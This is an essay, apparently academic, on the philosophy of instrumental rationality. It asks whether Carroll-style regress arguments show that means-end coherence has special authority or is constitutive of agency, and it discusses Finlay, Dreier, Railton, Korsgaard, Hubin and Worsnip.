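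Finlay's explanation depends on the first premise, and he accepts that the explanation fails if motivation is not essential to desire. Other philosophers hold that desire consists in feelings, in judgements about what is good, in the way some outcomes act as rewards, or in dispositions to behave. Finlay finds these theories unconvincing but does not examine them at length.

### People who want something and do nothing

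A depressed woman wants to see her brother. She knows that he would come if she rang him, and the phone is next to her bed, but she doesn't ring. A rationalist can say that the norm still applies to her but depression prevents her from responding to it, since Korsgaard lists depression among the conditions that interfere with rationality. But Broome's requirement concerns intentions, so it doesn't apply if she hasn't decided to see him. In that case the rationalist needs a norm about desires, like the one in the Picasso case, and has to be sure that no other desire, such as a desire to be left alone, has ruled out ringing.

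Smith would ask whether she lacks the capacity to be instrumentally rational or has it but isn't exercising it. Suppose she had promised to ring. On Smith's account of responsibility, she has an excuse if she broke the promise because she lacked the capacity, but not if she merely failed to use it. This distinction is useful, but depression may also have weakened the desire itself, in which case her capacity could be intact.

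On Finlay's account, if a depressed patient is actively wanting to see her brother, something going on in her mind must be aimed at seeing him. Perhaps she rehearses what she would say, or minds when a nurse moves the phone. That fits many depressed people. But she might lie there missing him terribly and never think about how she could see him. She may imagine him sitting by the bed, but Finlay does not count fantasising about an end as a direct expression of motivation towards it. He would have to say that at that moment she has only a disposition to want to see him, which is hard to believe of someone in her state.

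Desires about things that one cannot affect are a problem for Finlay alone. Suppose a student sat an examination last week and badly wants to have passed. She knows of no means to this, so there is none that she ought to take, and no step for a capacity to make. Nor is having passed strictly an end of hers, because she is not aiming to bring it about. But if desiring is seeking, as Finlay holds, she must be seeking something that she knows she can do nothing about. Finlay thinks that this may be the most threatening objection to theories like his. He replies that we look for means automatically even then, because some process of thought must bring to mind that nothing can be done. This is plausible for the moment when she remembers that she has handed in her paper, but less plausible for the days that follow, when she already knows that there is nothing to do and still wants to have passed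 as much as ever.

Broome's man singing on the windowsill of the burning hotel is the hardest of the three to explain, because he is not enraged, grieving or depressed. A rationalist can easily say what is wrong with him but has trouble explaining why he goes wrong. Korsgaard holds that reason requires a person to do something only if knowing the relevant considerations would move him to do it when nothing was interfering with his rationality. If nothing is interfering with the singing man's rationality and he still isn't moved, it seems to follow that reason does not require him to go through the window.

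Smith raises this problem in a footnote about people who are incapable of coming to want the means. He says that if the means-end principle is a norm of reason, such people clearly have a reason to take the means. So rationalists must either deny that such people are possible or give up Korsgaard's condition. Smith was not sure which they should do. He had once doubted that we could imagine such a person, but no longer did. A rationalist who wants to keep the practical Tortoise as an example of irrationality should probably give up the condition.

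The capacity account lets us describe the singing man exactly as Broome does: he intends the end, has the belief, and does not put them together. This doesn't explain why he fails to, and perhaps nothing does. But there could still be evidence that he has the capacity, for instance if he would have climbed out promptly during a fire drill.

Finlay cannot accept the case as described. On his account, the man is no longer seeking to stay alive, because he has found a satisfactory means and is doing nothing further about it. Either some other motive, such as a fear of the drop, is holding him back, or he has stopped actively wanting to live. Broome's story rules out the first explanation, and the second does not fit a man who fully intends to be alive tomorrow. Finlay can reply that the story is incoherent, and he does say that the strange failures rationalists describe are impossible. But it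 is more plausible that nobody could fail like this with all of his ends than that nobody could do so even once, so a single failure like this man's is best accepted as described.

### Whether the regress starts again

None of the three accounts has to lead to the practical regress, but each could if described carelessly. To avoid both this regress and the companion regress about belief, a rationalist has to say that accepting the norm consists at least partly in moving from ends to means as the norm requires. The rationalist's account is then close to Smith's. The main remaining difference is whether the agent must in some sense see her step as appropriate. A rationalist who insists on this has to explain how the agent can see it that way without a prior belief.

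Although Smith calls the exercise of the capacity a psychological state, alongside desire and belief, John needs nothing else to combine the three. Exercising the capacity just is combining the desire with the belief. The regress would return only if he had to want to exercise the capacity and then take the means to doing so. People sometimes set out to be more rational about their ends, but if they always had to do this first, they would never start taking the means to any end.

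Finlay adds no further state, so there is nothing for the practical Tortoise to acquire and then fail to act on. If he is right, she cannot actively want a drink, believe that her coin will get her one, and have no motivation at all to insert it. But she could have some motivation and never get beyond the early stages. She might compare machines, count her change and work out which slot takes which coin, and then do the same for the next drink. Finlay says that a belief about means channels a desire, but in her the channelling always stops before she inserts the coin. Giving her a desire to go further wouldn't help, because she would only make plans about that too.

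## Whether the regress gives instrumental reason a special authority

Railton and Dreier both tried to use the practical regress for more than explaining how people come to take means. Railton used it to answer a sceptic about practical rationality, and Dreier used it to argue for a form of instrumentalism, the view that all reasons for action are reasons to take means to the agent's ends. Someone could accept either conclusion without the other, and the arguments for them fail at different points.

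### Railton's sceptic

Railton starts with the usual view about belief, that two people with the same evidence and background beliefs have the same reasons to believe a given thing, whatever their personal goals. He wanted a principled basis for this view, and then something similar for action. The worry behind his sceptic's question is that if practical rationality has authority over people only because they happen to care about being rational, it seems unlikely to provide reasons that don't depend on anyone's goals.

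The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply in two stages, which we can set out like this:

1. In asking why she should be practically rational, the sceptic is asking whether it would advance her ends.
2. Anyone who asks this is already committed to instrumental rationality, because she treats service to her ends as what would settle the matter.
3. If this commitment were just another of her ends, it would guide her only if she were already committed to taking the means to her ends.
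4. So the commitment is not just another end, which she could dismiss at will.

The first premise is true of some sceptics. A man whose family nags him to plan ahead may well ask what planning has ever done for him. But people also ask "why should I?" without having their own ends in mind. A woman who asks why she should tell a dying friend the truth may already know that a lie would suit her better, and want to know whether there is any reason to be honest apart from what suits her. A sceptic could ask the same about being rational.

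Railton's defender might say that even this sceptic displays the commitment, because asking a question is a means to finding something out. She does, but she can still question the commitment, just as a smoker can ask why he should smoke while he is lighting a cigarette. Admittedly, he could put the cigarette out and keep asking, whereas she could not stop taking means and keep inquiring. She therefore needs the commitment in order to inquire, but it does not follow that she ought to have it, and we would need another argument to conclude that it is part of being an agent.

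The last step is also too quick, because something that is not an end may still be something she could dismiss. Fluency in French is not an end, but a woman can decide never to speak French again and let it fade. There are also ends that people cannot dismiss, such as most parents' end of keeping their children safe.

The encyclopedia draws an objection from Wedgwood's *Railton on Normativity* (2005) that relies on this gap. The sceptic may regard her rationality as a capacity and still ask why she should exercise it. Unlike the practical Tortoise, she regularly takes the means to her ends, and she can agree with everything the regress shows about desires.

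She may be asking for something impossible, because she could act on our answer only by using the capacity she is asking about. Suppose we tell her that people who take the means to their ends have better lives. To act on this, she would have to treat a better life as an end and her rationality as a means to it. This limits what we can say to her, but people can use a capacity to examine it, as someone with failing eyesight reads the optician's report with her own eyes, and they may judge it unfavourably. A man who ruins every holiday by planning each hour could correctly work out that he would enjoy himself more if he thought less about means.

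His case also shows that a reason to have a disposition need not be a reason to act on it every time. In the encyclopedia's more sinister example, a woman intends to kill her boss, believes that poisoning the office coffee is a necessary means, and knows that she ought to give up the plan. Instead she forms the intention to poison the coffee, which makes her means-end coherent. It is hard to see what reason she had to exercise her capacity in this way. She did have a reason to become coherent by abandoning the plan, but that reason came from the value of her boss's life. If she could not abandon the plan, then on Raz's view her functioning properly in this respect would have no value on this occasion.

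The sceptic can even admit that incoherence feels uncomfortable. Niko Kolodny attributes the discomfort to a person's own beliefs about her reasons. When we tell someone that rationality requires her to change her attitudes, we are pointing out what she already thinks she has reason to do. Since she may be wrong about that, the requirement's authority is only apparent. The poisoner is a difficulty for Kolodny too, because she seems to satisfy some requirement when she settles on the coffee against her own judgement. But his account still lets the sceptic explain the discomfort without conceding that people ought to be coherent.

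Railton's reply works against a less careful opponent. This opponent agrees that her ends give her reasons, but says she will give up her commitment to taking the means to them as soon as it becomes a nuisance, just as she gave up the piano. When she asks whether something is a nuisance, she is asking how it affects her ends, so she still relies on the commitment she says she is ready to give up.

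### Dreier's argument for instrumentalism

Dreier uses the regress to deny that M/E is on a par with morality, because no desire could do for M/E what a concern for others might do for morality. His argument, with one premise added to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy report of it, runs as follows:

1. We normally give someone a reason to act by getting her to see how the action bears on her ends.
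2. This does not work on someone who never makes the means-end step, and giving her a further desire does not help.
3. So accepting M/E is a condition of being receptive to reasons at all.
4. No other practical principle is a condition of this kind.
5. So instrumental rationality has a special status, and "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

The fourth premise is the added one, and without it nothing would justify the word "only". It gets some support from a real asymmetry between M/E and prudence. If a young man does not care about his old age, we can try to get him to care, and if we succeed he will start saving. We can't help the practical Tortoise in this way.

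The conclusion could mean several things. If it means that the only truth about reasons is that they pass from ends to means, there are no reasons at all, since nothing gives us a reason for any end in the first place. If it means that every reason is a reason to help bring about some state of affairs, some states of affairs could still be worth bringing about whether or not anyone wants them. According to the encyclopedia, Dreier is endorsing the Desire-Based Theory, on which people have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present desires for things wanted for their own sake. This version does threaten morality, since acting morally may not satisfy those desires.

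The main objection is that what someone needs in order to respond to reasons doesn't determine which reasons there are. Suppose a child is drowning and a man on the bank has a rope. To respond, he must see that throwing the rope would get her out, and be moved to throw it. This takes means-end reasoning, but his reason to throw the rope may still be the danger to the child rather than any desire of his.

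The encyclopedia also describes a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war, and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. He is very good at the means-end step. The Desire-Based Theory implies that he ought to press the button, while a theory that ties reasons to what is independently valuable implies that he ought not to. Reflecting on the practical Tortoise doesn't help us choose between them.

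A Humean can add the premise that a consideration is a reason for someone only if it could move her. It would follow that the practical Tortoise has few reasons or none, but not that everyone else's reasons come from their desires. If the child's danger could move the man on the bank even if he had no prior desire to save children, the premise would allow it to be a reason for him. The Humean will deny that it could move him without such a desire, but that denial is the Humean theory of motivation, and if that theory is true, the Humean hardly needs the regress.

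The practical Tortoise may also be more receptive to reasons than premise 3 allows. She can hum, because humming needs no means. If we play her a beautiful tune and she hums it because it is beautiful, she seems to have responded to a non-instrumental reason. If she also acts on her judgements about what she ought to do, she can respond to reasons that way too. So she may be unresponsive only to instrumental reasons.

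Dreier's defender could answer that humming this tune is a way of doing something beautiful, and so a means in a broad sense. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special about Humeanism*, uses such a sense when he counts climbing Everest as a means to climbing the tallest mountain in the world. In that sense, repaying a loan is also a means to keeping a promise. A Kantian who thinks that people must keep their promises, whatever they want, could agree that they do so by taking "means" of this sort. The broad sense therefore saves premise 3, but it leaves a conclusion that a moralist could accept.

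### The parallel with reasons for belief

If Dreier's reasoning is sound, similar reasoning should apply to Carroll's own Tortoise. The Tortoise will not apply modus ponens, so we cannot give it a reason to believe anything by presenting it with an argument of that form. The parallel conclusion would be that the only ultimate reasons for belief are those that modus ponens provides. But a woman who sees rain through the window has a reason to believe that it is raining, without inferring this from a conditional. The encyclopedia, citing Jollimore, suggests that someone may have a reason to believe something simply because the available evidence supports it, whatever she is disposed to infer.

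Jollimore also remarks that purely formal methods need something to work on. Deduction takes us from some beliefs to others, so we must get some of our beliefs in another way. Means-end reasoning likewise needs ends to start from. Desire might supply them all, but so might a recognition that some things are worth pursuing.

Jollimore describes a view of the second sort that gives desire a role. On this view, some things are worth pursuing whether or not one wants them, and some are not worth pursuing even if one does. Others, presumably including a second helping of pudding, are worth pursuing only if one wants them. Someone with this view can accept everything the regress shows about means.

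Dreier's defender could reject the parallel by arguing that perception supplies and corrects beliefs, while nothing comparable supplies ends. That may be true, but Humeans and their critics have always disagreed about whether anything besides desire can supply ends. The case of the practical Tortoise, who has plenty of ends, is not evidence for either side.

Jollimore also considers people who refuse to believe what science tells them there is good evidence for. We may think them foolhardy, but he finds it a stretch to call them irrational, since it must be possible in principle to doubt rationally whether the sciences provide compelling evidence. Someone who refuses to accept moral reasons could likewise be unreasonable without being irrational. This weakens the inference from M/E's special status. Even if only those who flout principles like modus ponens are strictly irrational, we do not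 conclude that scientific findings give nobody a reason to believe anything. Similarly, an immoral person may have reasons to act morally even if she need not be irrational.

### Which instrumental principle

The regress also leaves it unclear which principle has the special status. M/E is one candidate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses many others, most of them with counterexamples. One principle says that a reason for an end is also a reason for anything sufficient to achieve it. Broome points out that a hungry man could end his hunger pangs by eating a sandwich or by killing himself, and many people would deny that his hunger gives him any reason to kill himself.

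A different principle says that if someone ought to achieve an end, he ought to take any necessary means to it. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he can't review it unless he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so perhaps he ought to decline.

Defenders of these principles can reply, for example, that the hungry man may have a reason to kill himself that is so heavily outweighed that it sounds absurd to mention it. But the regress is irrelevant to whether such replies succeed. Someone who applied none of these principles could not start applying one by adopting it as an end, whether the principle was true or false. So if the regress singles anything out, it is a general readiness to take means, and people can have this readiness without any view about which means they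 have reason to take.

### Requirements to combine attitudes

Brunero (2005) concludes, more modestly, that the higher-order commitment to combine ends with means cannot itself be another of the ends or means it combines. Suppose we list a woman's ends in one column and the means she takes in another. The commitment is to keep the second column matched to the first. If we add it to the first column, she has one more end but still nothing that connects the columns.

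Brunero says that this does not support instrumentalism. The explanation does not depend on the columns containing ends and means. The first column could list what someone believes she ought to do, and the second what she intends. If the columns do not match, adding another belief about what she ought to do only lengthens the first column. Philosophers call the requirement she violates enkrasia, and on Brunero's account the regress arises for it just as it does for means-end coherence.

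Dreier's defender can still reply that a desire can make up for weakness of will, but not for the practical Tortoise's defect. Suppose a weak-willed man takes the means to his ends but does not act on his judgements about what he ought to do. If he acquires a strong desire to do what he ought, he may start doing it, because each right action will now serve one of his ends. The Tortoise does not take the means to its ends, so a further desire would not help.

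However, if acting on "ought" judgements and taking means are separate capacities, there is a matching remedy for her, since convincing her that she ought to insert her coin may get her to do it. Each capacity can partly stand in for the other, and neither remedy would help someone who lacked both. So M/E is not the only principle of its kind, though premise 4 of Dreier's argument requires it to be.

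Later writers have tended to treat instrumental rationality as one part of rationality among others. Wieland (2013), in *What Carroll's Tortoise Actually Proves*, follows up Brunero's paper by asking what Carroll-style arguments prove about rational requirements in general, meaning requirements to have certain attitudes given one's other attitudes. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* notes that it was once common to regard practical rationality as wholly instrumental, and cites Dreier as an example. It lists means-end coherence, enkrasia and consistency among one's intentions as standard examples of what rationality requires.

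Brunero wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article with Kolodny, so its criticisms of Railton and Dreier are partly his own. In a 2020 book, he explains what is wrong with means-end incoherence without using the regress. If the thirsty person is means-end incoherent about her drink, then either her belief about what getting it requires is false or her intention to get it will fail.

This explains well why incoherence is a defect in a set of attitudes, whatever the end. But it doesn't show that an agent always has a reason to remove the defect. It would be better for everyone if the woman who intends to kill her boss remained incoherent and failed.

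### Norms without a further ground

Hubin is an instrumentalist who doesn't rely on the regress, but he has to answer a different challenge. He holds that a person's ultimate ends are neither rational nor irrational in themselves. Korsgaard and others object that an end gives someone no reason to take the means unless there is a reason to pursue the end. To supply that reason, Hubin would have to say that people ought to pursue what they value, which is not a principle about means.

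Hubin answers with a comparison from the philosophy of law. A parking fine may be valid because a by-law authorises it, and the by-law because a statute does. Eventually we reach a basic rule for identifying what counts as law. Hans Kelsen thought we have to presuppose that this rule is valid. H. L. A. Hart replied that the question of its validity does not arise, because a law is valid if it passes the tests the basic rule sets. The basic rule itself is in force only because people accept it. Likewise, if a metal bar in Paris is the ultimate test of what counts as a metre, it makes no sense to say we are assuming the bar is the right length.

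Hubin treats a person's values in the same way. An action is rationally advisable for her because it stands in the right relation to what she values for its own sake. Her values are brute facts about her psychology, and we cannot sensibly ask whether they are rationally advisable in themselves. Hubin calls the result "groundless normativity".

The practical regress could help Hubin only with pure instrumentalism, his name for the thesis that reasons pass from ends to means. It may seem to support him more broadly, because the readiness to take means is not one of the ends that it serves, just as Hart's basic rule is not one of the laws that it validates. But the practical regress takes the end for granted and is about how the agent gets from that end to the coin. Hubin's critics have a different regress in mind, in which they ask what reason there is for the drink, and then what reason there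 is for whatever makes the drink worth having.

Hubin regards that thesis as a conceptual truth, so he doesn't need further support for it. In his 1999 paper he defends it with the case of a man who desperately wants the respect of his estranged brother. A psychosurgeon offers to operate on the brother and make him respectful. The man seems to have a reason for the end but no reason to accept the offer. Hubin replies that the man wants respect he has earned, which the operation would not produce. Hubin thinks no counterexamples remain once we describe an end so that it includes everything the person cares about in how it comes about.

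The defence seems successful, but the thesis now has very little content. As Hubin stresses, it is compatible with almost any account of which ends there is reason to pursue, and he thinks Kant was committed to it. So whatever authority this principle has, it does not help Humeans against their critics.

Hubin thinks instrumental criticism is special, and he explains why without mentioning Carroll. Some philosophers hope to show that immoral people are irrational. Hubin says they have already beaten the immoralist with the club of immorality, to no effect, and want a bigger club. But if being rational meant giving equal weight to other people's interests, the immoralist could say that she doesn't care about being rational either. She can't say this when we criticise her for failing to do what her own values recommend, a charge Hubin calls "unshruggable".

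The practical Tortoise cannot say that she doesn't care about the drink, because she does. So she cannot dismiss the charge of irrationality, but she still leaves her coin in her pocket. Hubin allows for such people and says that they have a special kind of practical defect. Jollimore notes that Hubin draws no sceptical conclusions about the force of the charge.

Some scepticism seems warranted, because Hubin grants that rational advisability is only one perspective from which to judge an action and does not settle what to do. He would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons those values give them. His position is consistent, but it gives instrumental reason less authority than Railton's sceptic wanted justified.

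Philosophers disagree about whether instrumentalists can stop at this point. *Practical Nihilism* discusses an argument that instrumentalism is unstable, so one must either adopt a richer view of practical reason or accept nihilism, which gives up instrumental reasons as well. Korsgaard concludes that we must adopt the richer view, because she thinks nihilism is not an option from the practical point of view. The paper argues that it is an option, which would leave her argument incomplete.

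The regress does not rule out nihilism. A nihilist can put a coin in a drinks machine when she is thirsty, and agree that her readiness to do so is not one of her desires. She denies only that she has any reason to put the coin in.

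## What it could mean that means-end coherence is constitutive of agency

Constitutivists hold that some norms apply to agents because they follow from what it is to be an agent or to act. The practical regress doesn't establish this view of the means-end principle. Even if the readiness to take means is not a desire, and nobody could acquire it by acquiring one, it doesn't follow that people have it simply because they are agents. A colour-blind man could not come to see red by acquiring a desire to see it, yet plenty of agents lack colour vision. The regress leaves open that the readiness to take means is also a capacity agents can lack, though a much more useful one.

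### The premise that the regress does not supply

To reach a conclusion about agency, we have to add something about what it is to have ends:

1. The readiness to make the means-end step is not a desire, and nobody can acquire it by acquiring one.
2. Nothing counts as having ends unless it makes some means-end steps.
3. Nothing counts as an agent unless it has ends.
4. So nothing counts as an agent unless it makes some means-end steps.

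Premise 2 is the missing one. Premises 2 and 3 together entail the conclusion, so the argument doesn't need the regress, which supports only premise 1.

The missing premise also implies that the practical Tortoise is impossible. A constitutivist may still reason about her, as a mathematician may suppose there is a largest prime to show that there isn't one. But he can't treat her as a possible person who happens to lack something.

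One reason to accept the missing premise is that we need some way to tell ends from idle wishes. A man who would like to speak Italian, but never opens a book or takes a lesson, only wishes that he spoke it. Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, points out that any account of the mind has to explain what makes something an intention and not merely a desire. A natural answer is that an intention affects what we do once we see what carrying it out would take. If a creature's wants never led it to take any means, we could not tell its intentions from its mere desires in this way.

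Another reason comes from how we find out what people think and want. In Worsnip's example, we know that Tim intends to drink a beer, and we see him heading for the fridge. We conclude that he believes there is beer in the fridge, rather than that the fridge is empty and the only beer is in the garage. But unless we assume that his intentions and beliefs fit together, his walk to the fridge is no evidence for one belief over the other. The idea goes back to Davidson, who argued that we must take people to be rational to interpret them at all.

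This second reason is weaker than it looks, because a creature might have ends that nobody could discover. Some philosophers reply that having an attitude just is being interpretable as having it. That would supply the missing premise, but the premise would then depend on a disputed theory of mind.

The premise must also be restricted to ends that one cannot achieve straight off, which excludes ends like humming. Even then it is very weak, because a creature that made the step once a week would satisfy it. It does not imply that agents are means-end coherent, or that they ought to be. Philosophers who call means-end coherence constitutive of agency usually mean something stronger, but they don't all mean the same thing.

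### A single lapse

We can compare what their claims imply about one case. The thirsty person at the vending machine nearly always takes the means to her ends. Today she is means-end incoherent about her drink, because she does not intend to insert her coin. She is fully aware of her intention, her belief and the intention she lacks.

We need to exclude two innocent explanations, as Brunero (2023) does in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence* for a similar case, in which a swimmer intends to race tomorrow but does not intend to register. People need a little time to bring their intentions into line, so suppose that the thirsty person has been standing there for ten minutes and that a friend has pointed out the problem. She might also trust herself to decide later, so suppose that a caretaker is about to switch off the machine and that she still intends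 to have the drink.

### Incoherence as impossible

The strongest claim is that having an end entails pursuing the means one believes necessary. If so, we have misdescribed the thirsty person. Either she no longer intends to have a drink or she doesn't believe she needs to use the coin.

Kant sometimes seems to make this claim. He wrote that it is analytic, or true because of the concepts involved, that if I fully will an effect, I also will the action it requires. But he also treated the principle as an imperative, and he thought imperatives apply to a will that can either follow them or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we should perhaps read him as saying only that rationality requires us to will the means. He did once qualify the claim by adding that it holds so far as reason has decisive influence on the person's actions.

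Finlay, who thinks that desiring an end already involves seeking it, accepts that the means-end norm would be impossible to violate and concludes that there is no such norm. In *Against All Reason?* (2009), he responds to rationalists who argue that even a desire-based view of reasons relies on one norm that does not depend on desire, namely that I ought to take the means to whatever I desire. If Humeans accept this norm, they seem to have no principled ground for rejecting others, such as moral ones. Finlay replies that a genuine norm must be one that agents can reasonably be expected to comply with and that it is possible to violate. He considers versions of the norm drawn from Henry Sidgwick, Jean Hampton and Korsgaard, and concludes that none meets both conditions.

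The vending machine illustrates the difficulty. If the norm requires people to take the means that are in fact necessary, the thirsty person violates it when the only working machine is in the basement and she has no idea it is there. But we could not reasonably expect her to go down and use it. If the norm instead requires people to take the means to everything they desire, she violates it whatever she does, because she also wants to keep her coin. Again, we could not reasonably expect her to comply. We could reasonably expect her to take what she believes to be the necessary means to an end she is really pursuing, but if Finlay is right about ends, she cannot fail to do this.

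Finlay proposes that each desire for an end gives rise to its own requirement to pursue the means. The thirsty person's thirst would be the source of the requirement to use her coin, and there would be no need for a general norm requiring her to serve her desires.

The argument depends on cases like that of Brunero's swimmer being impossible, and her case gives us a reason to doubt that they are. She has just decided to race tomorrow, so she has an end, though she has done nothing about it yet. A defender of the impossibility claim could borrow from the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, who treats forming an intention to paint a fence as the limiting case of making an early start, much like painting the first inch. On this view, the swimmer began to pursue her end when she decided to race. Brunero replies that this works only if she goes on to do something, because otherwise her decision isn't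 the beginning of a longer activity. If she never takes any means, it seems better to say that she had an end and failed to pursue it.

### Whether a norm must be open to violation

Finlay's argument also assumes that nobody can be subject to a norm that is impossible to violate. Hubin illustrates the oddity of such norms with the king in *The Little Prince*, who wants above all to be obeyed and so fits his commands to what he expects his subject to do. Nobody disobeys him, but his commands don't guide anyone. Korsgaard likewise thinks that empiricists cannot explain how the means-end principle guides us, because on their version, as Tanyi reports, nobody can violate it.

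In *The Error Condition*, Fix explains the assumption by contrasting norms with descriptions. If a piece of fruit falls faster than a supposed law of gravity allows, we have misstated the law, but someone driving on the left along Route 66 does not show that we have misstated American traffic law.

It is less obvious who has to be capable of the error. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, distinguishes three answers:

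- On the logical reading, there must be some kind of action that would violate the norm, but the agent herself need not be able to do it.
- On the weak imperatival reading, she must be able to do it, for whatever reason.
- On the strong imperatival reading, she must be able to do it through a genuinely practical error, and not just because of a defect in her theoretical reasoning.

If the thirsty person puts her coin into a broken machine because she has carelessly concluded that it works, her mistake is theoretical. In our case nothing is wrong with her beliefs, so her lapse is practical. Lavin rejects the strong reading because it implies that a perfectly rational being, who never acts wrongly, is not subject to any norms. It does seem strange that a norm would stop applying to someone because she had become too good to violate it.

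Even the logical reading gives little help to those who want to keep the norm and accept that incoherence is impossible. On that reading, according to Fix, some possible agent must be able to make the error. But Finlay's claim is about what it is to have an end, so if it is true, no possible agent could be means-end incoherent. Finlay's inference from impossibility to the absence of a norm therefore looks sound on all three readings, and a constitutivist who wants a norm should deny that incoherence is impossible.

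### Willing as a commitment to the means

In her 1997 paper, Korsgaard holds that willing an end includes a commitment to take the means, and people can fail to live up to their commitments. She writes that "willing an end just is committing yourself to realizing the end". On this view, the thirsty person committed herself to using her coin when she willed the drink, and she is now breaking that commitment. If this is right, it explains what is wrong with her on this occasion, even if she is usually reliable.

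The difficulty is Korsgaard's account of willing. She thinks a person who wills an end prescribes it to herself as a law, which requires her to see it as good in some way and to think there is a reason to pursue it. But suppose the machine sells only sugary drinks, which the thirsty person's doctor has told her to avoid, and she has decided to have one without thinking there is anything to be said for it. Then she has not willed the drink in Korsgaard's sense, so she has no commitment to break. Yet if she intends to have the drink and won't use her coin, she seems just as incoherent as someone who has willed it.

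Wallace's truant teacher chose the beach in this way, and Wallace thinks people sometimes even choose an action because it seems bad to them. Korsgaard explained weakness of will by saying that we can make an exception of the moment or the case. Wallace replies that this could mean two things. The person may accept a principle that permits her to give in this time, but then she is not acting against her own judgement. Or she may intentionally violate a principle she accepts, but then her choice does not express her acceptance of a principle that supports it.

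Korsgaard brings in principles because she thinks a choice must commit a person to something general. Otherwise, she argues, nothing would count as failing to follow through, and we could not distinguish what the person does from what her desires make happen in her. Wallace agrees that it must be possible to fail, but a plan such as "I shall insert the coin, in order to have a drink" is already general enough to make failure possible. The thirsty person can fail to carry out the plan whether or not she thinks it is a good one.

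We could therefore keep the commitment and drop the endorsement, but we would then have to explain why the commitment has any authority over someone who sees nothing good in her end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wallace explains this by appealing to norms of belief. Intending to do something involves believing that it is possible. The thirsty person believes that she cannot have a drink unless she intends to use her coin, and she knows that she does not intend to. If she draws the obvious conclusion, she will believe that she cannot have a drink. But because she intends to have one, she also believes that she can. These beliefs contradict each other, which is a fault whether or not she sees anything good in having the drink.

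However, this account seems to lead to the wrong advice, a problem the encyclopedia raises for a closely related view. People who discover a conflict among their beliefs should normally follow the evidence, and the thirsty person has excellent evidence that she does not intend to use her coin. If the trouble were only in her beliefs, she should conclude that she won't get a drink and give up the end. But deciding to use the coin would fix the incoherence equally well.

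Lavin has a different objection to Korsgaard, who insists that it must be possible for a rational being to disobey any principle that binds her. As Fix explains it, a constitutivist says that the capacity to act is partly a capacity to follow certain principles. If the possibility of error is just as essential, the capacity to act is also partly a capacity to violate them. Being an agent then no longer commits anyone simply to following them.

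Fix develops the objection into a regress much like Carroll's. Suppose people have one capacity for complying with principles and another for deviating from them. We can ask which one a person should use. Whatever the answer, she could comply with it or deviate from it, so we have to ask again. Fix concludes that we should not think of deviating as a second activity alongside complying. Someone who adds 36 and 18 and gets 2 is exercising her capacity to add, though badly, rather than a separate capacity for getting sums wrong. This seems the right reply on Korsgaard's behalf, because her view requires only that failure be possible, not that people have a special capacity for it.

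### Complying often enough to have a will

Another argument in the same paper requires less of the agent on each occasion. In it, Korsgaard remarks that someone who always gives in to timidity, idleness or depression never really wills an end. One desire after another would control what such a person did, so she would not exist as an agent. To have a will at all, she has to take the means to her ends often enough.

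This is close to the missing premise, and it is plausible. But it implies very little about the thirsty person, whose will is in no danger, since she bought a drink yesterday and will probably buy one tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver that the argument gives someone a reason to comply only when her other lapses are numerous enough to threaten her status as an agent. Even then it seems to give the wrong reason, like that of a driver who slows down only because he would lose his licence for one more offence.

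A constitutivist could reply by distinguishing what it takes to engage in an activity from what it takes to do it correctly. A chess player who once moves a bishop like a rook has made an illegal move, but she is still playing chess, although someone who pushed the pieces around at random would not be. Fix's account of capacities suggests how this could apply to action. In his view, the nature of a capacity sets the standard for each exercise of it, and our capacity to act is in part a capacity to take sufficient means to our ends. If forming and keeping an intention is an exercise of this capacity, then the thirsty person is exercising it badly today, however well she did yesterday.

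This answers Kolodny and Shaver better than pointing to the danger of losing one's will, because it shows how a single lapse could be a defect. But it does not show that she has a reason to correct the lapse, any more than the woman who intended to kill her boss had a reason to settle on poisoning the coffee. Fix's account would also have to explain why leaving the coin in her pocket is a bad exercise of the capacity to take means and not simply a failure to exercise it, as when someone never starts a sum.

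### A disposition to revise incoherent attitudes

Worsnip asks what makes a combination of attitudes incoherent, rather than trying to derive a norm from the conditions for being an agent. He counts the lack of an intention as an attitude. On his account, a combination is incoherent if it is part of the nature of the attitudes that anyone who has them all is disposed to give up at least one under conditions of full transparency. Under these conditions, she knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, and she isn't deceiving herself or keeping them in separate compartments of her mind. Worsnip developed the account in his 2021 book *Fitting Things Together*. The book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the account's starting point as the observation that people struggle to maintain incoherent attitudes and hesitate to attribute them to others.

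The account allows for ordinary incoherence. In one of Worsnip's cases, you intend to tell a friend that her partner is cheating on her, and you know that to do so you must phone her today. Because the call would be awkward, you avoid thinking about the intention and the belief together, and you never intend to phone. Worsnip thinks Finlay is right about much here but goes too far in calling such failures impossible.

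Worsnip thinks that if someone said she intended to tell her friend, could do so only by phoning today, and had no intention of phoning, we would naturally hear this as a joke. If she were serious, he would say that she doesn't really intend to tell her friend, though she may wish to. He would presumably say the same about the thirsty person, because we have stipulated that she knows about her intention, her belief and her failure to intend the means. On his view, either she knows her own mind less well than we stipulated, or she wants a drink without intending to get one.

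An obvious objection is that this protects the theory from any counterexample, since Worsnip can reclassify anyone who reports being knowingly incoherent. He replies that every substantive theory of belief or intention implies that some people misdescribe their own attitudes. That is true, but we still need a reason to think the thirsty person is one of them. Suppose she has told her friend that she is getting a drink, turned down a sip of his, and planned the next half-hour around having one of her own. Apart from her failure with the coin, she has every mark of someone who intends to have a drink.

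Worsnip allows a more lenient verdict when he discusses weakness of will. Most philosophers think people can knowingly be weak-willed, so he grants that the disposition to revise comes in degrees and that something can sometimes block a weak disposition. He prefers a stricter view of means-end incoherence, but says that extending the concession to it would still yield a version of his view. The extension seems wise. The thirsty person would then be fully aware of her incoherence and disposed to end it, but something would be stopping her on this occasion.

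The result is more modest than Korsgaard's claims. Worsnip takes no stand on whether people have a reason to be coherent, and he does not treat means-end coherence as special. He explains the incoherence of circular preferences in the same way. A philosopher might prefer working on an article to volunteering, volunteering to watching television, and watching television to working on the article, as long as he compares them only two at a time. Once he has all three clearly in view, he will feel pressure to change one of these preferences.

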